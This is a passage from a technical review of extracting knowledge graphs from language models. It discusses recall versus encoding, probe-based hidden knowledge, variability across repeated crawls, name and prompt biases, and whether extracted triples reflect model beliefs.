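Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the article's text, and that it knows the fact only if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. A model that can name the club but not the band may therefore encode the fact without knowing it. They always tested encoding without "thinking" (any intermediate text that a model produces before its answer) to avoid counting facts that the model had worked out on the spot.

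One paper tested 13 models. The best, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, these models failed to recall between a quarter and a third (the paper gives both 25–33% and 26–34%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they did not encode.

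Smaller models lack many facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded was 85% for the model with 1 billion weights and 23% for the one with 27 billion.

Recall failed most often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% in the popular group and 63.3% in the obscure one. This matters for crawls because most of the entities they reach are obscure.

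Recall also depended on which entity the question asked for. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked for the entity that comes second in the article, but 74.0% when asked for the one that comes first. In multiple-choice versions, asking for the first entity was no harder. Models could often recognise an answer they had failed to produce, so a fact may be missing from one entity's page in a graph even though the model would give it when asked about the other entity.

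These percentages don't translate directly into a graph's coverage. A model counts as knowing a fact only if it succeeds on all four questions, whereas a crawl needs the model to state the fact only once, when prompted about either entity. A crawl might therefore do better than the percentages suggest. But it might also do worse, because each question points to a particular fact, while a crawl's prompt names only an entity. The low coverage Giordano and Razniewski found suggests that the second difference matters more, although they used different facts and mostly different models.

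It may also explain why thinking helped so much here, while extra reasoning effort did little for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on open-ended requests. Thinking about a question gives the model something specific to search for. The comparison is imperfect because Calderon and colleagues switched thinking on and off, whereas Giordano and Razniewski only varied its amount.

The 95% to 98% figure applies to clearly stated facts in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training text. A model may encode a much smaller share of what is in local newspapers or company records. Calderon and colleagues also discarded facts whose questions had more than one possible answer. They tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the preceding text, but some may have remained.

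### Knowledge that never reaches the output

A model might never state some of the facts it knows, however many times it is asked. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such facts by comparing a model's answers with its internal activity.

They measure knowledge by how well a score separates correct answers from plausible incorrect ones. For each question, they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculate:

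K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

One of the questions Gekhman and colleagues used is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model, Gemma 2 9B, could easily confuse it with a BMW engine that is also called the B58. Two of the candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", are correct and four, including "BMW", are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma is more likely to generate the correct answer in three of these pairs, so K is 0.375. When they instead asked Gemma whether each answer was correct, and used the probability of "True" as the score, K was 0.625.

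Both scores are external, meaning they use only the probabilities the model gives to words. The internal score comes from a probe, which is a simple linear classifier. Its input is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes while processing a question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe to recognise correct answers, mostly using other questions the model could already answer. For the Volvo question, the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, so K was 1.

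"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" defines a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a clear enough margin. The experiment covered three models of 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, 1,000 answers were sampled from the model, and the recorded answer was added if it was missing. The probe, which supplied the internal score, beat all three external scores for every model and relation.

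The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For example, a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%, so the result does not mean that 40% of the facts are hidden.

For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the recorded answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer. A crawl that asked those questions would almost never find the triples, even if it repeated each one hundreds of times. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the recorded answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

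The probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores had no such training, so part of the gap may reflect what the probe learned about correct answers in general. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and the comparison covered only three.

### Internal access or a better context

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better context may be enough to bring out much of this hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in one wording, with no text leading up to the fact. Three researchers worked on both papers, and Calderon and colleagues present their account as complementary. However, the two explanations lead to different expectations about what prompts can achieve.

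*Inside-Out* gives the context explanation some support. Asking the model whether an answer is correct worked better than the other external scores in every setting, and for Llama it closed much of the gap to the probe. So asking a different question recovered some of the knowledge that seemed hidden when the model had to generate an answer. But a gap remained, and Calderon and colleagues did not look at internal activity, so they cannot say whether a helpful passage would have closed it.

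Their test could also miss hidden knowledge. If a model fails to complete a passage, they count the fact as not encoded, even though a probe might still pick out the right answer. The largest Gemma 3 model could therefore encode some of the 23% of facts it appears to lack.

Researchers could address the disagreement by taking the questions for which only the probe identifies the recorded answer and giving the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to each fact. If the model then produced most of the answers, a better context would have been enough to elicit those facts. If it kept failing while the probe kept succeeding, prompts would seem unsuitable for extracting them.

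Improving the context would be more convenient for graph extraction, because it would also work for closed models such as GPT-5.1. But the passages that Calderon and colleagues used exist because someone had already written about the facts. A crawl that relied on such passages would again find mainly what people had thought to record, which is the availability bias that crawls were supposed to reduce. A probe is similarly limited because it ranks answers that someone supplies and cannot list facts by itself.

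### What a missing triple tells us

A fact may be missing from the graph because the crawl never reached the entity, because the model returned a short or empty list, or because the model would recall the fact only with more context or when asked about the other entity in the triple. Or the model may not encode the fact at all. This last explanation is more likely when the graph contains a larger share of the facts that the model does encode.

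Let e be the probability that the model encodes a fact, before we look at the graph, and c the probability that the graph contains the fact if the model encodes it. If we ignore lucky guesses, a fact that the model does not encode is always missing. By Bayes' rule:

P(encoded, given that it is missing) = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)]

Suppose e is 0.95, as for the best models on Wikipedia facts, and c is 0.35, about the highest coverage that Giordano and Razniewski found. A missing triple then lowers the probability that the model encodes the fact only from 95% to 92.5%. For a more obscure fact with e at 0.5, it falls from 50% to 39%. These inputs come from different models and facts, but the result would be similar for any graph with low coverage.

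A missing triple is stronger evidence that the model doesn't encode a fact when the model nearly always states facts of that kind. If a crawl returned a date of birth for 99% of the people whose dates the model encodes, c would be 0.99, and with e at 0.95, a missing date would lower the probability that the model encodes it to 16%. Researchers could estimate c for a single relation by asking the model direct questions about a sample of facts, with and without helpful context, and calculating what fraction of the facts it answers correctly are in the graph. For the 32 people about whom GPT-5.4 returned nothing, a few questions about their birth dates and occupations would give much better evidence than the empty lists of whether the model lacks these facts or encodes them without stating them.

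## Repeating the extraction and changing its settings

A fact can also be missing from a graph by chance, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Hu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Of the answers, 52 had about 21 triples each and 32 had about 38. Their program could not read another ten, and they do not account for the remaining six.

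The 52 shorter answers contained 1,116 triples, of which 79 were distinct. If the answers had been identical, there would have been only about 21. The average overlap between these answers was 0.67, although some of them differed only in wording.

The published graph has 41 triples about Bush, the crawl's starting entity, so it probably contains one of the longer answers. A second crawl would more likely have received a short answer and recorded about half as many facts about Bush.

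### Ten crawls of the same topic

A full GPTKB crawl is too expensive to repeat many times. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski ran much smaller crawls, each limited to a single topic. They named the topic in GPTKB's prompts and told the model to return an empty list for any subject outside it. The topics were ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies.

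Giordano and Razniewski crawled each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, using the same English prompts and the same seed each time. The seeds were the Babylonian king Hammurabi, the television character Sheldon Cooper and the index itself. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to its minimum of 0. A hosted model's output can still vary at this setting, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words it chooses. They did not merge similar names or relations afterwards, so their results describe the raw output of the crawls.

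They compared runs in two main ways. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of items they share, divided by the number of different items in both sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one run finds "Hammurabi", "Marduk Temple" and "Nebuchadnezzar", and another finds "Hammurabi" and "Temple of Marduk". The runs share one of four distinct names, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.25. This measure treats the two names for the temple as different entities.

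The second measure allows for differences in wording. Two names count as a semantic match if an embedding model rates their similarity at 0.95 or higher, out of a maximum of 1. If the two temple names pass this threshold, two of the three names in the first run have a match in the second, and both names in the second have a match in the first. The semantic match rate is the average of these shares, 67% and 100%, which is 83%.

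| Topic | Entities per run | Triples per run | Jaccard overlap of entities | Semantic matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,670 | 11,671 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 1,137 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 1,656 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

The size of the graphs varied much less than their contents. For Babylon, the number of entities had a standard deviation of about 200, or 12% of the average. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed", meaning that the runs often contain the same things in different words.

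The rise from 0.33 to 58.3% supports this less than it appears to, because the two measures have different denominators. If two runs have n entities each and share s of them, the Jaccard overlap J is s/(2n − s), while the share of one run's entities that appear in the other is s/n, which equals 2J/(1 + J). A Jaccard overlap of 0.33 therefore means that about 50% of a run's entities reappear under exactly the same name, and allowing for different wording raises this only to 58.3%. The rise is from about 58% to 61% for the television series and from about 68% to 69% for the DAX 40.

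Closer comparisons of the first two Babylon runs also suggest that most of the unmatched entities are really missing from the second run. Of the 1,060 entities in the first run with no exact match in the second, only 152 had a semantic match. Giordano and Razniewski checked 20 of the unmatched entities by hand. Five were in the second run under another name, such as "Marduk" instead of "God Marduk". Two appeared as plain text because the model had not classified them as entities. The other 13 were missing. A single omission can remove a whole branch of the graph, and for ten of the 13, the second run had also missed the entity that led to them in the first run. For the other three, it lacked the connecting triple.

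Triples agree across runs less often than entities do, because the subject, relation and object must all match. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 distinct triples, of which 32,461 (61%) appeared in only one run and 1,160 (2%) appeared in all ten. The full counts imply that about 36% of the triples in one run reappear word for word in a second run. On average, 28% of a run's triples appeared in none of the other nine, so an eleventh run would probably have added thousands more.

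### Which entities come back

Agreement was higher for popular entities, which Giordano and Razniewski identified by the number of statements Wikidata has about them. In the Babylon crawls, the Jaccard overlap was 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the most popular quarter of those it includes. Semantic matches rose from 48.7% to 72.3%.

One likely reason is that a crawl has more routes to a popular entity. If each route has a 50% chance of appearing in a given run, an entity with one route is found in half of runs, and an entity with four independent routes in 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). This difference would arise even if the model could state facts about both equally reliably.

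The results for a mythical creature called the Celestial Bull fit this explanation. Two of the ten runs contained the same seven triples about it, and the other eight contained none. This suggests that the model's facts about the creature are fairly stable and that most runs did not query the model about it. Some of the other runs may have included the creature under its more common name, the Bull of Heaven.

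An entity that appears in every run, however, may not be described consistently. Hammurabi was in every run because he was the seed, but the number of triples about him ranged from 14 to 40, and one pair of runs had only three in common. By contrast, most runs included the same ten triples about Ereshkigal, goddess of the underworld.

### Changing the seed, temperature, language or model

Giordano and Razniewski then varied one setting at a time for the Babylon topic. They tried ten seeds, including the obscure goddess Tashmetum and the *kudurru*, a type of inscribed stone. They ran ten crawls with the temperature raised to 1, one crawl in each of ten languages, and two crawls with each of six models.

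| What changed | Variation in number of entities | Jaccard overlap of entities | Semantic matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Seed | 0.10 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model (finished crawls only) | 0.43 | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.01 | 21.8% |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.90 | 0.06 | 28.1% |

The second column gives the standard deviation divided by the mean.

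Changing the seed or temperature altered the graph barely more than repeating the extraction with the same settings did. Two runs with different seeds shared only about half of their entities. Using the same seed and a temperature of 0 therefore does little to make a crawl repeatable.

In their GPTKB 2.0 paper, Hu and colleagues cite the seed result as confirmation that their starting point does not matter. However, the Babylon crawls continued until they ran out of new names, whereas the GPTKB crawls stopped early, and the seed can still affect which entities a crawl reaches before it is stopped. Every Babylon prompt also named the topic, which probably helped bring the crawls back to the same material.

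The effect of language is harder to measure. A Polish name and its Arabic equivalent count as a match only if the embedding model gives them nearly identical lists of numbers, and machine translation adds errors. Some of the drop to 21.8% must come from these matching and translation problems. But the number of entities, which can be counted without translation, also varied widely. The Turkish crawl ended with 412 entities and the Russian one with 6,016, while English crawls averaged 1,670. With only one run per language, the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are far larger than those between repeated English runs. A graph extracted with English prompts, like all three versions of GPTKB, may therefore be a poor guide to what the model would state in Turkish or Russian.

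The model comparison includes only GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, because the crawls with the other three models never finished. Semantic matches fell to 49.7%, only about nine percentage points lower than when GPT-4.1-mini is compared with itself. Many of the differences between single graphs from two models could therefore also have appeared between two graphs from the same model.

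### Crawls that never end

A crawl ends when the model has answered requests about every name in the queue and its answers contain no new names. All 30 repeated crawls of GPT-4.1-mini ended, as did all 20 with a different seed or temperature. The Babylon crawls took about three hours each. In the language test, seven of the ten crawls ended, but Giordano and Razniewski stopped the Italian, German and French ones after 96 hours.

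The results also depended on the model:

| Model | Crawls that ended | Average time | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 hours | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 hour | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
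| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 96 hours | 5,199 | 16,550 |

Llama 4 Scout produced more than 200 times as many triples about Babylon as GPT-4.1-mini, but much of the output was useless. It invented Wikidata-style identifiers, such as "Q768509", and treated them as entities. It also strayed off topic, returning Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. DeepSeek-R1 classified "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken, a smaller model, often broke the required output format. It also got stuck repeating a syllable in a king's name ("Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu"), creating a new entity each time. The Italian crawl with GPT-4.1-mini kept adding qualifiers to existing names, turning "government of Elam" into "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

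A small change in how readily a model produces new names can greatly change the size of the graph. Suppose a crawl has already found the main entities, and each request about a remaining name adds m new names on average. If m stays constant and below 1, each remaining name leads to 1/(1 − m) names on average, including itself. That is 2 names if m is 0.5, 10 if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. If m is above 1, the crawl can grow without limit. For real entities, m should fall as the crawl uses up the topic, but a model can keep inventing names indefinitely.

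Giordano and Razniewski suspect that failure to finish is related to how often a model makes things up. Their later benchmark, *Beyond Questions*, gives this some support, since Llama 4 Scout returned triples for most of the fictitious entities it was given. A model that describes almost any name it receives will keep filling the queue. Llama 4 Scout's low coverage in the same benchmark also suggests that its enormous Babylon graph does not reflect unusually broad knowledge.

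A crawl that ends by itself may still be incomplete. All ten repeated Babylon crawls ended by themselves, yet each missed about half of the entities found in any other. A crawl ends by itself when the model's replies to its particular requests mention no new names, even if the model could state more about the topic.

The Babylon crawls went about 20 steps deep, so Giordano and Razniewski propose, as a rule of thumb, that a larger general crawl that stops at step n should have finished the topics it reached by step n − 20. GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5 stopped at step ten, so by this rule neither can be expected to have finished any topic as broad as Babylon. They may have finished narrower topics, since the DAX 40 crawls needed only about eight steps.

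### Combining several runs

Keeping only what several runs have in common makes the result more stable. Giordano and Razniewski took the Babylon entities that appeared in all of runs 1 to 3, then did the same for runs 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Semantic matches between the three sets averaged 75%, up from 58.3% for single runs. But the sets had only 689, 564 and 671 entities, each less than half as many as a typical run.

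For the published graphs, they used a more lenient rule and kept each triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. For Babylon, this left 12,738 triples, slightly more than a single run produces. They chose three because the number of surviving triples drops steeply up to that point and more slowly afterwards. The shape of that curve doesn't show which triples are true or which ones the model encodes.

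Keeping only the triples that appear in all of three runs excludes more rarely stated facts than keeping those that appear in at least three of ten. If the runs are independent and a triple has a 50% chance of appearing in each, it has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of appearing in all of three runs and a 95% chance of appearing in at least three of ten. For a triple with a 10% chance per run, these figures fall to 0.1% and 7%.

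So even the lenient rule removes most of what a model states only occasionally. It discards 40,582 of the 53,320 distinct Babylon triples, including all seven about the Celestial Bull. Some of the discarded triples reword ones that remain, and others are probably inventions. Giordano and Razniewski did not check accuracy in this study, so it is unclear how many of the discarded triples are correct facts about obscure entities. The higher agreement for popular entities suggests that obscure ones will lose the largest share of their triples.

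Publishing the number of runs in which each triple appeared would avoid this loss. Readers could then apply a high threshold when they need a stable graph and a lower one when they want unusual facts. The ten runs would still cost about ten times as much as one. That is affordable for small crawls, since all the experiments in this study cost about $80 in OpenAI calls, but ten runs on the scale of GPTKB v1.5 would cost more than $140,000.

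### Repeatable is not the same as faithful

A triple that appears in all ten runs is unlikely to result from a chance word choice. But every run used the same prompt, so anything the prompt contributes will be repeated along with the model's own content. For example, GPTKB's suggestion of "5 or 10" facts for less popular subjects affects every run in the same way. Giordano and Razniewski acknowledge that they did not vary the wording, whereas BertNet averages scores over many differently worded prompts.

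*Beyond Questions* partly fills this gap by comparing six prompt formats, but it measures their effect on accuracy and coverage, not whether the same triples come back. It also includes five runs of each model, whose overall scores hardly differed. The triples could still have differed between runs, since the Babylon graphs had similar sizes but shared only about half of their entities. To test whether the contents depend on the wording, researchers could run the same small crawl several times with each of several prompts. If graphs from two prompts differed more than graphs from repeated runs of one prompt, the extra difference would come from the wording.

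Even a triple that passes such a test may describe only how the model answers questions about one of its two entities. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the spouse of a person's spouse, it usually failed to name the original person. The model might name a person's spouse correctly in every run and still fail whenever the question starts from the spouse. Repeating the crawl would make the first answer look reliable without revealing that failure.

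Variation between runs does not make a graph unfaithful, because the model's own answers may vary, as GPT-4o-mini's figures for the length of the Elbe did. A graph that keeps only the more common figure would be easier to reproduce, but one that records both figures and how often each occurred would describe the model better.

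## Whether a triple shows a stored fact, a guess or an effect of the prompt

A model can produce a true triple in every run without having stored the fact. For example, it may produce (Jean Marais, native language, French) because it learned from its training text that Marais, a French actor, spoke French. It may instead know nothing about him and infer the language from the name "Jean". Or the prompt may make "French" the most likely answer for any name. The triple looks the same in all three cases, and more than one explanation can be true at once. To tell these explanations apart, researchers change the name, the prompt or the model itself and check whether the answer changes.

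### Guesses from names

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze found in *E-BERT* (2019) that BERT often relies on what a person's name looks like. Among four French-speaking actors, BERT gave French as the native language of Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed questions from LAMA whose answers could be guessed from a name. Their first filter dropped a question if the answer was part of the subject's name, as with the Fiat Multipla, which Fiat makes. It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For the second filter, they asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common, and dropped the question if the recorded answer was among BERT's top three. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages. The smaller BERT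 model's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both.

A further test suggests that the remaining questions were not simply harder. The researchers replaced each name with a list of numbers computed from Wikipedia's text and links, so that BERT could not use the spelling. This version scored 29.1% on the full set and 28.2% on the filtered one.

A removed answer was not necessarily a guess. BERT may associate "Jean" with French and also have learned that Marais spoke French, so the 20.2% does not estimate how many facts BERT has stored.

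The problem also affects crawls, since models often return triples even about entities that Giordano and Razniewski invented. If a model also guesses about an obscure real person, some of its guesses about nationality and language will be right and will pass a web check. The descriptions in GPTKB 2.0 help the model identify an entity but also give it more to guess from.

An easy control would be to ask the same question about made-up people. Suppose a crawl returns "Italian" as the native language of an obscure Italian footballer. If the model also answers "Italian" for several invented footballers with Italian names, the triple is little evidence that the model has stored anything about the real one.

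Personal names matter less for BertNet, whose triples are mostly about ordinary things. RoBERTa might accept (rice, ingredient for, soup) merely because rice is a food and soup is a dish. For such general statements, a sensible inference may be as good as a stored fact, but such inference fails when the details matter. *RelBERT* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2023) cites a study in which language models accepted both Paris and Rome as the capital of France.

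### Answers that fit the prompt

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how far BERT's answers depend on the prompt. They built WIKI-UNI, a test with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every possible answer to a relation occurring equally often. The five most common correct answers to a relation account for 48% of its questions on average in LAMA, compared with 8% in WIKI-UNI. If BERT responded mainly to the subject of each question, its own answers should have been much more varied on WIKI-UNI, but its five most frequent answers still covered 52% of the questions, compared with 58% in LAMA. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

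The researchers then hid the subject, leaving prompts such as "____ was born in ____", and recorded BERT's probabilities for the second blank. For more than half of the relations, the correlation between these probabilities and the answers BERT gave when the prompt included the subject was above 0.6. Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT's answers are guided guesses, influenced mainly by the prompt and moderately by the subject.

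By the paper's own figures, the most common answer to each WIKI-UNI relation is correct for only 1.7% of questions on average, so a model that ignored the subject could not score much higher. Most of BERT's 16.5% accuracy must therefore depend on the subject, though perhaps only on the subject's name. WIKI-UNI also has more rare answers, which BERT may have learned less well, so prompt bias may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

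Prompt bias can also make one prompt look better than another. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, the hand-written prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA, while "x was born in y", from LPAQA's collection, scored 40.3%. The second prompt expresses the wrong relation, but it makes the model more likely to predict places that happen to be common answers in the test. Jiang and colleagues also reported a stricter score, which averages the accuracy for each distinct answer. Always choosing the most common answer scores 2.2% by that measure instead of 22.0%.

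### Prompts that learn the answers

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that a trained prompt can contain information of its own. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words of a prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts them to fit 800 known facts per relation. With OptiPrompt, the smaller BERT model scored 48.6% on LAMA, compared with 42.2% with AutoPrompt. They then trained prompts for a network with BERT's design but random weights, so it had learned nothing from text. OptiPrompt still got some correct answers, which can only have come from the facts used to train the prompts.

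The training facts did not overlap with the test facts, but they revealed general patterns. A simple classifier that counted the words in subjects' names learned from them that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It correctly answered 24.6% of the questions in LAMA overall and 62.0% of those about manufacturers.

Zhong and colleagues called a fact "easy" if this classifier, or a BERT network that started with some or all of its weights random, could predict it after training on the same facts. They called the rest "hard".

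| Prompts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 percentage points over the hand-written prompts on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement came from facts it could get right even if BERT hadn't stored them. For the relation "position held", its prompt made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. But as Zhong and colleagues point out, the split doesn't explain any single answer, because BERT may have stored many of the easy facts and there may be other ways to guess some of the hard ones.

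This objection hardly applies to BertNet, which uses readable prompts and only two to five example pairs per relation, too few to provide much information about which answers are common. The bias that Cao and colleagues found does apply, because readable prompts also make some words more likely than others. It may be even worse in pair search, because the first entity's probability depends only on the prompt.

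Crawls don't use trained prompts either, but some include worked examples. Cao and colleagues found that adding ten examples to each question raised BERT's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%, mostly because BERT more often gave the right type of answer, such as a city. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up BERT's ranking in 33% of cases, moved down in 31% and stayed in place in the rest. Cao and colleagues tested only masked models, but if generative models respond in the same way, LMCRAWL's examples may improve the form of its triples more than their content.

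They also found that an extra passage helps mainly when it contains the answer or enough clues to reconstruct it. Some of the passages that Calderon and colleagues used to test whether a model encodes a fact may contain such clues.

A prompt can also hide facts that a model has stored. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested masked and generative models with many prompts per fact, and found that the models hold more knowledge than even the best single prompt reveals. Prompt experiments alone therefore can't reliably set a minimum or a maximum for what a model has stored. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) instead estimates the causal effect of training-text statistics on a model's answers. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-5.1, because they don't have its training text.

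### Agreement between prompts and belief

Hao and colleagues argue that triples a model recognizes under varied prompts can count as its beliefs. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to test this inference. Elazar and colleagues collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations and checked whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. They measured consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has only one correct object, and made the task easier by restricting answers to the recorded objects.

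| Model | Correct with LAMA's pattern | Same answer under two patterns | Correct under all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT, larger version | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |

The first row is a serious problem for the argument, because a program that gives the same answer for every subject is perfectly consistent but has no beliefs about any of them. The larger BERT model also gave consistent answers fairly often when it was wrong. For facts it got wrong under every pattern, two patterns still produced the same answer 48.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for facts it got right at least once.

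BERT predicted Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger for three differently worded prompts. It may have a stable false association between the two, or it might predict Microsoft for most software. Testing other programs would help to distinguish these explanations, but more paraphrases about Yahoo! Messenger would not.

When Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT model only to give the same answer across patterns, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. Agreement is still useful evidence, because models tend to be more accurate on the relations where they are more consistent, but it isn't enough to establish a belief.

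Hao and colleagues cite Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) to support their use of the word "belief". But *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* requires more than agreement. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that even a thermostat has beliefs, in the minimal sense of having a state that carries information. It then adds conditions that a system can meet to varying degrees. Beliefs should respond to new information, combine with other information and show some logical consistency.

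Hase and colleagues turned these conditions into tests. A model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "Vipers are vertebrates" and "A viper has a brain". If training changes its answer to the first statement, its answers to the other two should also change. Its answers to "A viper is venomous" and "Chile is a country" should stay the same, because neither follows from the first. Models with about 100 million weights gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time, and their results on logical consequences were mixed. They concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

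They also drew what they call a belief graph. Each node is a whole statement, and a link from one to another means that changing the model's answer to the first also changes its answer to the second. Many of the links they found made no sense, and some statements affected a large share of all the others. An extracted knowledge graph doesn't show these dependencies. A link in it, such as one between Munich and Germany, represents a relation in the world, and triples are connected if they share an entity, whether or not the model's answers depend on one another.

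### Definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues formalized five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models and asked 105 people about a statement of each. About half of the respondents were philosophers and a third were computer scientists.

| Definition | What the model must do | Survey response |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Be confident of a true statement, accept everything that follows from it and accept nothing that contradicts it | 49% of philosophers disagreed; 52% of computer scientists agreed |
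| Justified true belief | Be confident of a true statement and have a justification for it | 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | Have the statement in its store of knowledge | 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | Believe a true statement only because it aims at the truth | 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
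| Predictive accuracy | Hold a true belief that usually leads to other correct, relevant beliefs | 60% of philosophers disagreed; computer scientists were divided |

On the loosest reading of the third definition, a model knows whatever it states. Hu and colleagues seem to accept this reading for GPTKB. Every extracted triple meets it, so saying that the model knows a triple adds nothing to saying that the model produced it. Fierro and colleagues advise against this reading because it makes knowledge indistinguishable from belief.

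The first definition is much harder to meet. When they asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses, it answered that the animals are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals under the first definition. It does know this under the fifth, since the rule that mammals do not lay eggs is usually right. A graph could help with this kind of test because a program can search triples for contradictions, although a contradiction might also come from wrongly merged entities.

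In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a belief from a model's behaviour and measure how well it predicts the model's outputs. They find that beliefs are a useful description of highly capable models, and that predictability generally rises with capability. This makes it more reasonable to speak of GPT-5.1's beliefs than of BERT's, but it doesn't show that any particular triple is one of those beliefs.

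### Stated facts and used facts

A belief should also affect what a model does on other tasks. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models for numbers such as the lengths of rivers and the populations of cities. They then asked them to compare two entities, for example whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They used six wordings for each comparison and put the names in both orders, which gave 12 versions.

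For every model, direct answers to comparison questions were correct less often than answers worked out from the numbers the model itself gave. The smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion weights, did barely better than chance on the comparisons. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made less accurate comparisons, so they evidently contained information that they often failed to use.

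Lehmann and colleagues looked for three shortcuts: the order of the names, the popularity of the entities, and how closely a name is associated with words like "longest". In ordinary data these cues often point to the right answer; the tallest mountain, for example, is also the most famous. So they selected comparisons in which each cue was right half the time and all combinations of cues were equally common. Order had the largest effect. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be correct when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to choose. Popularity raised the chance of a correct answer by 10–25%, and word associations by 5–15%.

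For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. An extracted graph could therefore contain the correct lengths of both rivers and still be a poor guide to how the model compares them. Models with 32 billion weights tended to follow their numbers when the two values were far apart and to use shortcuts when the numbers were less reliable.

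Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their choices also matched their stated numbers more often, by about the same amount, but the match was still far from perfect. In some cases the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify the choice. In others it gave different numbers from the ones it gave when asked directly, so it is unclear which number belongs in a graph. The largest models in this study are much smaller than the best current ones, and the trend with size suggests that the gap between stating and using facts has narrowed since.

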